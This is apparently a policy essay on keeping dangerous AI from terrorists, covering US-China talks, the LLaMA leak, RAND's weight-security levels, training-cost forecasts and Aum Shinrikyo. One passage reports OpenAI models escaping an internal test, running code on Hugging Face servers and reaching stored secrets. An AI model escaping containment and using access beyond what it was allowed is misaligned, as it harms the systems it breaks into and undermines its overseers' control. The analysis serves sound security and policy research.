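Experts from both countries were discussing such cooperation before their leaders met. In *AI risks from non-state actors*, a collection of essays from a long-running dialogue between the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University, Kyle Chan warns of "safety arbitrage", in which criminals and terrorists pick whichever country's models have the fewest restrictions. He proposes common safety guidelines, shared information about people who try to misuse AI, and a hotline for emergencies. These guidelines would limit what models may answer, but users can remove those limits from an open-weight model, so the guidelines would also have to cover which models a company may publish.

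The governments have since taken up part of this agenda. After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced a regular dialogue with China on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Axios. Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026) recounts that Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, and that the Chinese account said AI should stay "always under human control". Voice of America reported that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent also described an agreement to keep humans involved in military decisions, though no written statement from the talks mentioned it.

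These commitments are mostly about states losing control of AI or using it against each other. An incident channel could help after a terrorist attack, particularly if the attackers tried to frame the other country. But none of the reported commitments would stop a company from publishing a dangerous model. The talks suggest that the two governments are willing to discuss AI risks, but so far they are only weak evidence that the governments will restrict open weights.

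The United States and China would both have something to gain from a restriction, since a terrorist could use a downloaded model to attack either country. But China would give up more, because Chinese companies lead in open-weight models. Qi Haotian, one of the Chinese contributors to the Brookings collection, supports cooperation against specific misuse but opposes "broad limitations on capability diffusion", partly because they would hold back poorer countries.

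A ban would be unusually easy to monitor in one respect, because a company cannot publish a model in secret. Both governments could also punish a company that broke the rules. But they would discover a violation only after people had begun to download the weights. A state that wanted a model to spread could also let someone leak it and then deny responsibility.

A narrow agreement on pathogens seems more achievable than a general one. It would affect few ordinary users, and neither country could expect to escape a pandemic. It is too late to keep today's hacking abilities private, because GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro are already public. An agreement could still cover stronger models that companies in the two countries have not yet released.

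## Stolen and leaked weights, from Meta's LLaMA to the present

Even if governments agree to restrict what companies publish, weights can get out against a developer's wishes. That happened to Meta in March 2023 with LLaMA, one of the most capable language models of its time.

### The LLaMA leak

Meta announced LLaMA in February 2023 as a set of four models with 7, 13, 33 and 65 billion weights, according to *Runaway LLaMA*. It offered them to researchers who applied for access, rather than to the public as a chatbot, and CyberScoop reported that it decided case by case. Each successful applicant downloaded a complete copy of the weights, so Meta relied on every one of them not to share it.

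On Friday 3 March, about a week after applications opened, a user of the message board 4chan posted a BitTorrent link to the whole set of LLaMA weights. On BitTorrent, everyone who downloads a file also sends pieces of it to others. Someone then proposed adding the link to Meta's page on the code-sharing site GitHub. The developer shawwn (2023) told The Verge that he had downloaded his copy from Facebook rather than through the 4chan link.

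People began using the models at once. gHacks' *Brace for impact* (2023) quotes a user who had the smallest one running by 4 March in about 22 gigabytes of video memory, which a high-end gaming card could provide. A week later the programmer Georgi Gerganov published llama.cpp, free software that ran LLaMA on a laptop. Within days, Stanford released Alpaca, a chatbot built on LLaMA for $600.

Meta could ask websites to take down links, but it could not delete the copies on private computers, any of which could supply new downloaders. In June the US Senate Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, & the Law (2023) wrote to ask how Meta had assessed the risk and what it was doing about the model's "unrestrained availability". By then Meta could do very little, which is good evidence that leaks are irreversible. In July Meta itself published the weights of the next version, Llama 2. The leak caused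 little visible harm, but this is probably because LLaMA was too weak to help much with an attack, so it is poor evidence of what a leak of a dangerous model would do.

*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) counts LLaMA as one irreversible leak of a leading model and mentions a second, arguable case at the French developer Mistral. The company blamed an employee of a customer with early access. That leak, and probably Meta's, did not require a break-in. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025.

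### RAND's five security levels

RAND interviewed 32 experts, including government security specialists and staff of leading AI companies, and defined five security levels (SLs) according to the attackers each should stop.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Independent layers of defence |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack at random | Not specified |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Not specified |
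| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, well-resourced terrorist organisations, disgruntled employees, industrial spies | 2 |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading intelligence services and state-backed groups | 4 |
| SL5 | The few operations to which the most capable states give top priority | 8 |

SL4 and SL5 differ mainly in how much effort by a state they are meant to withstand. The leading states can each run more than a hundred standard operations a year, but only a handful that use their full resources. A frontier model might justify the larger effort.

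Terrorists and employees share a level because defending against them costs about the same, although their abilities differ greatly. An employee who works with the weights is already past most of the defences, while a terrorist group with no sympathiser on the staff still has to get through them. RAND's experts generally agreed that insiders are a significant source of risk.

At SL3, staff use the weights only through software that makes copying difficult, and more than one person must approve sensitive access. SL4 adds isolated storage and hardware that limits how fast data can leave. At SL5, weights that are not being used to serve customers stay on a network with no outside connection. RAND judged in 2024 that no developer could yet reach SL5, and that reaching it would probably require help from national security agencies.

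The size of a frontier model helps the defender. If a data centre limits outgoing traffic to a rate *r*, copying a file of size *S* takes at least:

time = *S* / *r*

If outgoing transfers were limited to 10 megabytes per second, for example, a thief could copy the four LLaMA models (about 236 gigabytes at two bytes per weight) in under seven hours. A two-terabyte model would take more than two days, giving the security team longer to notice. RAND's experts disagreed sharply about such limits, which some thought extremely useful and others thought ineffective and harmful to legitimate work. They disagreed even more about the highest security levels. Some thought SL3 would stop every attacker, while others thought nothing would seriously hinder a top-priority state operation.

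### What developers say about their own security

When Anthropic introduced its current standard, ASL-3, in May 2025, it described more than 100 controls, aimed mainly at sophisticated non-state attackers. The controls include a limit on outgoing traffic and a rule that two people must authorise access to weights. In February 2026 Anthropic said ASL-3 is not meant to stop state programmes that specifically target the company, insiders who can get access to systems that process the weights, or about ten non-state actors with state-level resources or backing. Because ASL-3 does not cover those insiders, it is weaker than RAND's SL3 in that respect.

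Anthropic's next risk report, in August, kept the same limits. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on a security blog, Anthropic said that no frontier developer, itself included, can yet stop the most capable state attackers. It expects the problem to get harder because developers are adding data centres whose security varies, and AI is improving attackers' abilities faster than defences are maturing. Stricter customer checks and measures against distillation also make stealing the weights more attractive, so if American companies end the distillation campaigns, they may face more attempts at theft.

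Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* sets July 2027 as the target for a major hardening of its internal systems. In May 2026 the company doubted that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years. By October it had built prototypes and planned to run some models in isolated environments soon, though it had done less work on physical security to match. Anthropic also says in the roadmap that its models could plausibly automate the work of large research teams as soon as early 2027, several months before the hardening is due.

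Some other developers promise less. In one framework quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, the developer promises to make theft extremely difficult for "non-state actors, and eventually state-level actors", but only once it sees evidence that its models are good at dangerous tasks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that some developers have made no public commitments on security. *Security*, a talk published by FAR.AI, mentions that developers sometimes still keep weights on researchers' laptops. This practice would not meet even SL2, which allows weights only on servers.

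### Breaches reported in 2026

Two AI companies disclosed serious breaches in 2026, but neither reported that anyone had taken weights. In April, contractors at companies that label data for Anthropic exploited a flaw to get a key that let them use models outside their assigned work. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that they had access to Mythos Preview for about two weeks. Anthropic cut off access within 90 minutes of receiving an outside tip.

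The contractors' work itself was a larger security gap. For eleven months, about 50,000 of them used Anthropic's models without the filters that block help with biological weapons. Anthropic's review found no clearly concerning misuse, but the company acknowledged that a malicious person could probably have got a job with one of the labelling companies. A terrorist group could have got unfiltered answers far more easily through such a job than by stealing several terabytes of weights.

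The second breach was the July attack on Hugging Face. *AISN #78* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that OpenAI's models carried it out after escaping an internal test. The models ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and also got into OpenAI's systems, where they reached hundreds of stored secrets, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI's Models Were Already Breaking Rules* (2026). Such secrets are typically passwords and access keys. Developers therefore have to protect weights from their own AI agents as well as from employees.

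The lack of any confirmed theft is only weak evidence that none has happened. Many of the security experts RAND interviewed said the vast majority of the top-level state attacks they knew of had never become public. A state that copied a model and ran it on its own computers would have no reason to announce the theft.

### From a state to an armed group

A terrorist group that cannot break into an AI company might still get a model if a capable state steals the weights and they then leak, or the state sells them or gives them away. The stolen weights could be more dangerous than the product they came from. Anthropic's Fable 5, which the public can use, has the same weights as Mythos 5, which only invited partners can use, but Fable 5 runs with broader filters. Those filters are not part of the weights, so someone who copied the weights of Fable 5 would have Mythos 5 with no filters.

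The best precedent for the second step is the US National Security Agency's loss of its hacking tools. From August 2016, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published tools that experts traced to the agency, and in April 2017 it released several powerful ones for attacking Windows. Nobody has publicly established how the group got them. Within weeks, other attackers built one of them into WannaCry, a program that locked users out of their files. According to RAND, WannaCry infected 200,000 computers in 150 countries, and NotPetya, which used the same tool in June, did more than $10 billion of damage. The United States and Britain blamed North Korea for WannaCry and Russia's military for NotPetya.

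The leak shows that even a wealthy intelligence service can lose its most dangerous files. A state that stole an AI model might not guard it any better. The leak is weaker evidence about terrorists, because hackers working for other states did the worst damage. One of those states was a pariah that would have struggled to build such tools itself.

In some ways, a stolen model is less likely to spread than the NSA's tools were. Hackers have to send a tool to their victim's computer, where someone may capture it. The security company Symantec found that Chinese hackers were using some of the NSA's tools a year before the 2017 release, and thought they might have copied them from an NSA attack. A model can stay on the servers of whoever stole it while it helps with an attack. A state that wanted to help an armed group could give it an account on those servers and withdraw the account later,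 without handing over the model file.

A leaked model would also be harder to use than the NSA's tools, which ran on an ordinary computer. To run one of the largest models, a group would probably have to use a cloud company's computers. Many companies legally host GLM-5.3, but a reputable one would refuse to host a stolen copy of Claude. RAND points out that a thief also needs the model's architecture, the design that the weights fit into, but may be able to work it out from the weights.

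A leaked model would be worse in other ways. Microsoft had issued a fix for the flaw behind WannaCry a month before the Shadow Brokers published the tool that exploited it, and the attack worked on computers whose owners had not installed the fix. No fix can disable a leaked model. Software makers would have to repair each flaw people found with it, and people could keep using it to find new ones.

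Stolen research is less useful to an armed group than stolen weights. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) warns that leaked know-how could in some cases make dangerous abilities easier to obtain, but a group without chips and engineers can do little with a better training method. Such know-how mainly helps states and companies, which may then train and publish models that terrorists can use.

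### How long a stolen model stays dangerous

A leak adds to the danger only until people can download an equally capable open-weight model. The newest files in the Shadow Brokers' first release dated from 2013, so someone may have held them for about three years before publishing them. If weights stolen today took that long to leak, they would be far behind the open-weight models available by then, since open-weight models now trail the frontier by four to seven months.

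Suppose that *k* states each hold a stolen copy, and that each copy has a chance *q* of leaking in any year. If the leaks are independent, the chance of at least one within *t* years is:

1 − (1 − *q*)^(*kt*)

If one state holds a copy of the weights, the copy has a 10% chance of leaking each year, and open-weight models are six months behind, the chance of a leak before they catch up is about 5%. If an agreement kept open-weight models five years behind, the chance would be 41%, or 79% if three states held copies. The 10% is only an illustration, but security against states clearly matters more when the rules on publishing weights are stricter.

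### Protecting weights from terrorists alone

Hendrycks and colleagues recommend security against terrorists and insiders but not superpowers, which corresponds roughly to SL3. But their strategy also aims to deny dangerous models to small pariah states, and SL3 would not reliably stop North Korea, whose hackers belong with the state-backed groups that SL4 is meant to stop. RAND cites a decade-old estimate, from a defector, that the country spent $400 million to $800 million a year on hacking. North Korea has also sold missiles abroad, so it might sell a model too.

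Protecting weights at SL4 would also delay North Korea longer than China. Stealing them gives China a head start of only months, but theft is North Korea's only way to get a full copy of a frontier model before similar weights are published.

The level of security needed to stop terrorists will rise. Nevo warns in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* that AI will increasingly strengthen attackers with few resources. RAND's levels describe what each kind of attacker could do in 2024, and a criminal gang using GLM-5.3 can already do work that once took more skilled people. Within a few years, SL3 may no longer stop the groups it was meant to stop.

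Hendrycks and colleagues still have a good argument for not putting SL5 first. As long as terrorists can download models a few months behind the frontier, perfect security at Anthropic or OpenAI would delay them only a little. But if the proposed treaty against publishing the most dangerous models worked, obtaining a stolen copy would become one of the main ways terrorists could still get such a model. Keeping weights from terrorists would then require keeping them from states as well.

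## RAND's cost model: how long training stays out of reach

If every developer kept its weights private and secure, a group that wanted a dangerous model would have to train one itself. Training a frontier model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, but the cost of matching an existing model starts to fall as soon as that model is finished.

### The access effect and the performance effect

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, describe this fall with two functions. A developer invests *i* dollars, which buy *b* operations of training compute, and the training produces a model with performance *p*:

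*b* = *f*ₕ(*i*) and *p* = *f*ₐ(*b*), so *p* = *f*ₐ(*f*ₕ(*i*))

The function *f*ₕ represents hardware, and *f*ₐ represents algorithms. Both improve over time, as better chips do more operations per dollar and better methods get more performance out of each operation.

The access effect is that training a model to a given level of performance gets cheaper over time. Training a program to classify the photographs in ImageNet, a standard test set, with 93% accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 by 2021, a fall of nearly fourfold a year. In 2022 the company Mosaic said it could match OpenAI's GPT-3 for a tenth of what GPT-3 had cost two years earlier, a fall of just over threefold a year.

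The performance effect is that a fixed sum of money buys a better model each year, which helps the richest developers too. Pilz and colleagues imagine a large company, a smaller company and an individual, each with a constant budget. The large company is the first to train a model with some new ability, followed by the smaller company and then the individual. By then, the large company has a much stronger model.

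Defenders with the best models may therefore keep an advantage over attackers with older ones, for example by finding software flaws before weaker models can exploit them. Pilz and colleagues see two limits to this. First, extra spending barely improves a model near a performance ceiling, so followers catch up. Programs have read handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, and a better one would add little. Second, some technologies favour the attacker. An excellent protein model may not find a cure for a toxin that someone designed with a slightly weaker one.

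The basic version of RAND's model assumes that budgets stay constant and that everyone learns of better methods at the same time. Both assumptions make followers look closer to the leading developers than they are, because the leaders now publish much less about their methods than in 2019 and keep spending more. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent $433 million on compute and infrastructure in 2023, and was spending at a rate of almost $40 billion a year by the third quarter of 2026.

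### When enforcement fails

In *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation*, a RAND report published in August, Sytsma (2026) adds a government or group of governments trying to stop the spread. Each actor in the model compares what a capability is worth to it with what it would cost. A group willing to pay $10 million does nothing while the price is $500 million, but tries to acquire the capability once the price falls to $10 million. As the price falls, more actors try to acquire the capability, even though their intentions have not changed. The governments are willing to let some of them have it but must stop the rest, so controls can become less effective even if nobody relaxes them.

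Sytsma concludes that such a regime fails only if three conditions hold at once, and that policy can influence two of them. RAND's summary of the report does not list the conditions, but its description of the model suggests these:

1. Progress in hardware and algorithms keeps lowering the cost of the capability.
2. More actors want the capability at its current price than the regime will tolerate.
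3. Stopping the others costs more than the regime can sustain.

On this reading, policy can do little about the first condition, because companies improve chips and algorithms for commercial reasons. It can influence the second by raising the price through export controls or rules on who may rent chips, and the third by making enforcement cheaper.

Raising the price of training stops only actors that would pay the old price but not the new one. If a control doubles the price from $10 million to $20 million, it stops a group that would pay at most $15 million, but not one that would pay $50 million. A group that could not afford $10 million was already unable to train the model.

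Cheaper enforcement can keep a capability restricted for longer, but how much longer depends on how the cost grows with the number of actors. Suppose, as an invented example, that ten unauthorised actors could afford a capability today, that watching each one costs $1 million a year, and that the regime can spend $100 million a year. If the number of actors triples every year, the cost exceeds the budget after 2.1 years. Halving the cost of watching each actor adds less than eight months. But if the total cost grew only with the square root of the number of actors, the budget would be enough for 4.2 years. The cost of checks by the few companies that make or rent out advanced chips might grow at closer to this slower rate, since each new customer adds little to it. The example shows why Sytsma recommends investing in methods whose costs grow slowly as the number of actors rises.

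### The crossing time

A simple formula gives the time until a particular group can afford to train a model. Suppose that training costs *C* today, that the group can spend *B*, and that the cost falls by a factor *k* each year. After *t* years the cost is *C* / *k*ᵗ. Setting this equal to *B* gives:

*t* = ln(*C* / *B*) / ln(*k*)

A group with $20 million, which a rich cult could raise, cannot afford to train a model that costs $500 million. If the cost falls threefold a year, the group can afford it after ln(25) / ln(3) ≈ 2.9 years, or after 1.4 years if the cost falls tenfold a year.

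Because the delay grows only with the logarithm of the cost, even a large cost increase adds little time. A control that doubles the cost adds ln(2) / ln(*k*) years, which is about eight months if *k* is 3 and under four months if *k* is 10. A second delay of the same length would require doubling the cost again. Sytsma therefore expects export controls and similar tools to provide a limited delay, not permanent containment.

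### How fast training costs fall

The factor *k* combines improvements in hardware and software, meaning algorithms and training data. Epoch AI finds that the performance of AI chips per dollar has risen 1.49-fold a year since 2023. Software matters more and is much harder to measure. Epoch AI's Anson Ho guesses in *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026) that better software cuts the compute needed for a given capability about tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the figure is between twofold and fiftyfold. Multiplying by the hardware trend gives a *k* of about 15, with a range of 3 to 75.

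The range is wide because developers rarely disclose how much compute they used, and most tests become too easy for models before anyone can track a long trend. With so little data, a few unusual models can distort the estimate. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed similarly and used around a fifth of the compute. If that pace continued for a year, the compute needed for the same performance would fall by a factor of more than 200 million, which is absurd. Ho thinks the comparison may not reflect real progress in software at all.

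*Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year* (Scher, 2025) gives the highest serious estimate. Scher identified the models that reached each of several levels of test performance with less compute than any earlier model, and measured how quickly the compute required fell. The median was 16-fold a year and a weighted average was 57-fold, but the results for individual levels ranged from twofold to 30,000-fold. A commenter suspected that two inefficient models, Llama 3.1 and Grok 3, explained the high figures. When Scher removed both, the median did not change and the average fell to 44-fold. It is harder to rule out that newer developers may train their models to do well on the tests, which makes progress look faster than it is. After considering other research, Scher's overall guess is 20-fold a year.

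Other estimates are much lower. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) collects three that cluster around three- to fourfold a year, including one by Anthropic's Dario Amodei. These provide less independent evidence about training than they appear to, because one comes from *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025), which studied the price of running models. That price has fallen five- to tenfold a year, but the drop helps only people who already have a model's weights or an account.

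A hidden group's costs would probably fall more slowly than these studies suggest, partly because much of the improvement seems to come from better data. Ho notes that leading developers spend billions of dollars on data, so some of the money they save on computing goes to data instead. The figures also include savings from distillation. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of a larger model's abilities for 3% of the compute, not counting the compute used to train the larger model. A group can save this much only if it has access to a model that is already good at what it wants its own model to learn.

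Some improvements also work better in larger training runs. In one experiment that Ho describes, the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, needed about a sixth of the compute of an older design in a tiny run, but only a twenty-sixth in a run 30 times larger. This dependence on scale would hold back a hobbyist more than a group with $20 million. At Grok 4's price per operation, that group could buy about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, well above the scale at which the Transformer's advantage becomes large.

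### Estimates for late 2026

Half a billion dollars is still a reasonable figure for the most expensive training run. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* tracks the record in Epoch AI's database, where the most expensive run up to July 2026 cost hundreds of millions of dollars, about ten times as much as GPT-4. The record has therefore roughly doubled each year since early 2023, more slowly than the 3.5-fold yearly growth Epoch AI finds for frontier models over a longer period. In 2024 Epoch AI projected that the largest runs would cost more than a billion dollars by 2027. One may already have done so without being reported, since developers disclose little about their newest models.

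Even for older models, the cost is uncertain. For GPT-4.5, Epoch AI used a rental price of $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour and ranges for the number of chips and the length of the run. Multiplying the low figures gives $130 million, and multiplying the high ones gives $1.2 billion. The actual cost is probably nearer the middle, at around $400 million.

Many capable models cost less than the record. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet each cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, according to statements by Anthropic and its chief executive that Epoch AI has collected. A larger training run, of 10²⁶ FLOP, would cost about $100 million at Grok 4's price per operation.

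On the other hand, a group must also pay for experiments. Final runs made up about 23% of research compute spending at MiniMax and 10% at OpenAI, as Denain and Wu found. If the group needed as many experiments as those companies, a $500 million run would imply a total of $2.2 billion or $5 billion. For a group with $20 million to spend on compute, the crossing times are:

| What the group must pay for | Cost today | *k* = 3 | *k* = 15 | *k* = 75 |
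|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final run of 10²⁶ FLOP | $100 million | 1.5 years | 7 months | 4 months |
| Final run at the record cost | $500 million | 2.9 years | 1.2 years | 9 months |
| The same, with experiments at MiniMax's rate | $2.2 billion | 4.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.1 years |
| The same, with experiments at OpenAI's rate | $5 billion | 5.0 years | 2.0 years | 1.3 years |

With the central estimate of *k*, the wait is between seven months and two years. The uncertainty about *k* matters at least as much as the uncertainty about the cost, because multiplying the cost by ten adds only ten months to the central estimate of the wait.

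Kimi K2 Thinking provides a check on these figures. It came within about two points of Grok 4 on Epoch's index, a gap of less than two months at the frontier's recent pace of 14 points a year. At Grok 4's price per operation, the compute for Kimi K2 Thinking would cost about $4 million, or between $18 million and $43 million with experiments included at the two companies' rates. The compute cost of a model nearly as good as Grok 4 had therefore fallen to about the group's budget by November 2025, much sooner than the table implies.

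Grok 4 was inefficient, so it was unusually cheap to match. Moonshot also had experienced engineers, and distillation may have helped it. The formula assumes that any group with enough money can hire such engineers, but a group in hiding may not be able to. The formula therefore shows when a group could afford to train the model, which may be well before it could actually do so.

Leading developers cannot make the wait permanent by spending more. Suppose that their spending on a training run grows by a factor *g* each year while the group's budget stays the same. The group's lag then grows each year by:

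ln(*g*) / (ln(*g*) + ln(*k*)) years

If *g* is 3.5, the lag grows by about six months a year when *k* is 3 and by about four months a year when *k* is 15. Permanent denial would require the lag to grow by a full year every year, which cannot happen while training costs keep falling at a steady rate.

### Adaptation buffers

Toner doubts that anyone can deny AI capabilities to terrorists indefinitely, and proposes using the delay to prepare instead. She calls the time between a capability's first appearance at the frontier and its wide availability an "adaptation buffer", during which defenders know what attackers will soon be able to do.

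To defend against hacking, Toner suggests helping operators of power grids and other critical infrastructure rework their security, building defensive tools with the best available models, and planning how to recover from a large attack. Against pathogens, she suggests screening orders for synthetic DNA, stockpiling protective equipment, improving disease monitoring, and developing vaccines and antiviral drugs that work against many viruses. She offers these as a sketch and leaves the details to specialists.

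Toner supports limited denial when it lengthens the buffer and defenders use the extra time. She sees value in developers keeping the strongest new models private, with openly available equivalents following months or years later. She objects only to trying to hold back a fixed capability forever.

Better forecasting also lengthens the buffer, because defenders can start earlier. Some developers now run trials to measure how much a model helps people with the steps of making a biological weapon. If such a trial gives six months' warning of a dangerous ability, defenders gain six months, whereas a control that doubles the cost of training gains them about three when *k* is 15. Toner judged in 2025 that the warning for one ability, helping novices to create known pathogens, had already come.

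*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026), a paper that models the choice between releasing and withholding an AI model, helps to show what a delay is worth if nobody uses it. Attackers catch up at a rate λ, so their average wait is 1/λ years, and future harm counts for less at a discount rate ρ. The share of the discounted future in which attackers have the capability is:

*F* = λ / (λ + ρ)

With a discount rate of 10% a year, withholding a model avoids 50% of the harm that attackers would do with it if they take an average of ten years to catch up, but only 9% if they take an average of one year. Withholding also slows down defenders who could have used the model. The paper proves that the case for release grows stronger as attackers catch up faster, and that under some conditions release is the better choice once they catch up fast enough. The calculation treats harm as a steady flow, which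 fits ransomware better than a pandemic. A one-year delay is worth a great deal if a single attack could kill millions.

The main weakness of the buffer strategy, which Toner accepts, is that defences may take longer to build than the buffer lasts. Operators of critical infrastructure may be unable to change their practices quickly, someone may find a technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking, and several new threats may arrive at once. If AI advances that fast, she writes, "I don't particularly like our chances."

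The buffer can also end long before a group can afford to train a model, because someone may publish or leak an equivalent. Epoch AI found that open-weight models lag by an average of four months, which is far too short to develop a new class of antiviral drugs. If developers stopped publishing dangerous models, the buffer could last up to one or two years, until training became affordable. That is a good reason to restrict publication of the most dangerous models, even if Toner is right that the restriction cannot last.

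For defences that take even longer, Sytsma recommends controlling the other things an attacker needs to turn a model's help into harm. Pilz and colleagues give laboratory equipment and synthetic DNA as examples. Better algorithms do not make these cheaper, and a DNA supplier can refuse a suspicious order without knowing which model, if any, the customer used.

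## Aum Shinrikyo: what a rich cult could buy

The calculations above assume a hypothetical group with $20 million, but much richer violent groups have existed. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious cult, had around a hundred times as much in today's money. It recruited scientists and spent five years trying to make weapons that would kill large numbers of people. It is one of the clearest examples of what happens when a non-state actor tries to build something dangerous itself.

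### A legal religion with a weapons programme

Shoko Asahara, a yoga teacher, gathered his first followers in Tokyo in 1984 and later preached that the world would soon end. In 1989 the Tokyo government recognised his group, Aum Shinrikyo, as a religious corporation, which gave it large tax breaks and made the police reluctant to investigate it. The US Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *Global Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction* (1995) found that the cult's net worth then rose from under 430 million yen to more than 100 billion yen (about $1 billion) in six years.

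That estimate is rough, and Aum could not have spent all of its wealth quickly, since that included about two dozen properties in Japan. It may even have been short of cash. In February 1995 its members abducted a follower's brother, who died in their custody. The World Religions and Spirituality Project's *Aum Shinrikyō Timeline*, a scholarly profile, says they wanted money from him, probably to help pay for weapons.

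Estimates of Aum's size differ because most of its members were casual. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations put worldwide membership at 40,000 to 60,000, with about three times as many in Russia as in Japan. The World Religions and Spirituality Project counts at most 10,000 in Japan, of whom about 1,100 had left their families to live in communes. Senior members included a heart surgeon, lawyers and science graduates of elite universities.

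In February 1990 Asahara and 24 followers ran for parliament, and all lost badly. He then taught that mass destruction was necessary to purify the world, and members with scientific training set up secret laboratories. Front companies bought the raw materials for sarin, a nerve agent. *Other Violent Incidents*, from Japan's Ministry of Justice, records that Aum killed eight people with sarin in the city of Matsumoto in June 1994. On 20 March 1995 Aum attacked the Tokyo subway, killing 13 people and injuring more than 5,800. Police raided its communes two days later and eventually arrested its whole leadership.

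### What limited it

Aum's biological programme appears to have harmed nobody. Between 1990 and 1993 its members repeatedly spread what they hoped was botulinum toxin or anthrax around Tokyo. One member fell into a vat of the supposed toxin and nearly drowned, but showed no sign of poisoning.

The best account of this failure is *Aum Shinrikyo* (Yuki, Hough and colleagues, 2011), a Center for a New American Security (CNAS) study led by Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary. His team interviewed and corresponded with former leaders of the cult, some of them on death row. Bleek, who contributed to the study in its early stages, draws on it in *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*. He thinks Aum most likely never obtained a dangerous strain of either bacterium, and would probably have failed at a later stage if it had.

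Aum had the money to spend millions of dollars on its weapons, but it lacked people with the right experience. The head of its biological work had trained in virology and knew little about growing bacteria, which Danzig said takes "a hands-on feel". Danzig thought chemistry was easier because a properly trained person can follow a recipe, according to CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011).

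The cult's organisation also hindered its weapons projects. Its leaders ran them personally and exaggerated their progress to please Asahara. Senior disciples competed for his favour, and many knew little about what the others were doing. The leaders also lost interest in projects quickly. They sent people to Serbia to look for Nikola Tesla's writings on earthquake machines, and bought land in Australia to prospect for uranium.

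Secrecy also slowed Aum down. It avoided ordering bacteria from official collections, presumably because the police could have traced the order. When police arrested three of its leaders in 1990 over a fraudulent land purchase, Aum expected a raid and dismantled its chemical and biological facilities. It did not resume the biological work until 1992. The police did not know they had interrupted a weapons programme. In 1993, after neighbours complained about a foul smell from an Aum building, officers collected samples, but nobody tested them until after the subway attack.

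Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies biological weapons programmes, thinks such problems are typical. In *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*, she stresses tacit knowledge, the skills that people learn by practice and cannot fully write down. Even the Soviet Union needed five years to start producing an anthrax weapon at a second site, although the staff there had detailed instructions and samples. They succeeded only after scientists from the original institute came to work beside them. Hidden programmes have more trouble because the measures that prevent detection also keep people from learning from each other.

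In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (2025), Roger Brent and Greg McKelvey of RAND reply that AI models can now put much of this know-how into words. They point to a Norwegian terrorist who carried out difficult chemical work to make a bomb. They also questioned three models from 2024 and found that their guidance on producing a virus was accurate. Ouagrham-Gormley answers that a beginner cannot tell good guidance from bad, and that even correct instructions don't give anyone laboratory skills. To settle this, someone would have to observe whether people with little training succeed in a laboratory with a model's help, which conversations with a model cannot show.

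For a group that wants to copy last year's AI model, training is probably closer to Aum's chemistry than to its biology. Developers publish many of their methods, and a rented chip works the same way anywhere. Engineers can often see within hours that a run is failing and go back to a saved copy, whereas Aum spread harmless liquids for years. Test scores would also make it harder for an ambitious deputy to exaggerate his progress. If the cult feared a raid, it could pause the run and resume it later from the saved copy. Keeping thousands of chips working together is more like Aum's biology, because it takes practice.

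### A training run on a tenth of Aum's assets

American consumer prices have slightly more than doubled since 1995, so Aum's $1 billion would be about $2.1 billion today. A tenth of that, $210 million, is one and a half times what MiniMax spent on research compute in a year. If the cult spent that tenth on computing and, like MiniMax, put 23% of it into the final run and the rest into experiments, the final run would cost about $48 million.

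Denain and Wu convert between dollars and computation with a formula that can be rearranged to give the size of the run:

FLOP = (dollars / price per chip-hour) × peak speed × utilisation × 3,600

At $2 per chip-hour, $48 million buys about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, assuming chips with a peak speed of 9.89 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second and 25% utilisation (the share of peak speed a run achieves in practice). Denain and Wu's ranges for price ($1.50 to $3) and utilisation (15% to 35%) give between 9 × 10²⁴ and 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The 2 × 10²⁵ figure is a twenty-fifth of what xAI used for Grok 4, but five times what Moonshot used for Kimi K2 Thinking, which scored nearly as well as Grok 4.

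How far behind the frontier would the cult's model be? As before, *C* is the cost of matching today's frontier, *k* the yearly fall in the cost of matching an existing model, and *g* the yearly growth in frontier spending. A model that led the field *L* years ago cost *C* / *g*ᴸ then, and costs *C* / (*gk*)ᴸ to match now. Setting this equal to the cult's budget *B* gives:

*L* = ln(*C* / *B*) / (ln(*g*) + ln(*k*))

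The record cost of a run has roughly doubled each year since 2023, so *g* is about 2. In the table, *C* is $2.2 billion, the cost of a record run with experiments at MiniMax's rate. The main figures use *k* = 15, and the ranges span *k* = 75 to *k* = 3. The last column uses the crossing-time formula.

| Share of Aum's assets | Budget for computing | How far behind the frontier | Wait until it can afford today's frontier |
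|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $21 million | 16 months (11 months to 2.6 years) | 1.7 years (1.1 to 4.2 years) |
| 10% | $210 million | 8 months (6 to 16 months) | 10 months (7 months to 2.1 years) |
| 50% | $1.05 billion | 3 months (2 to 5 months) | 3 months (2 to 8 months) |

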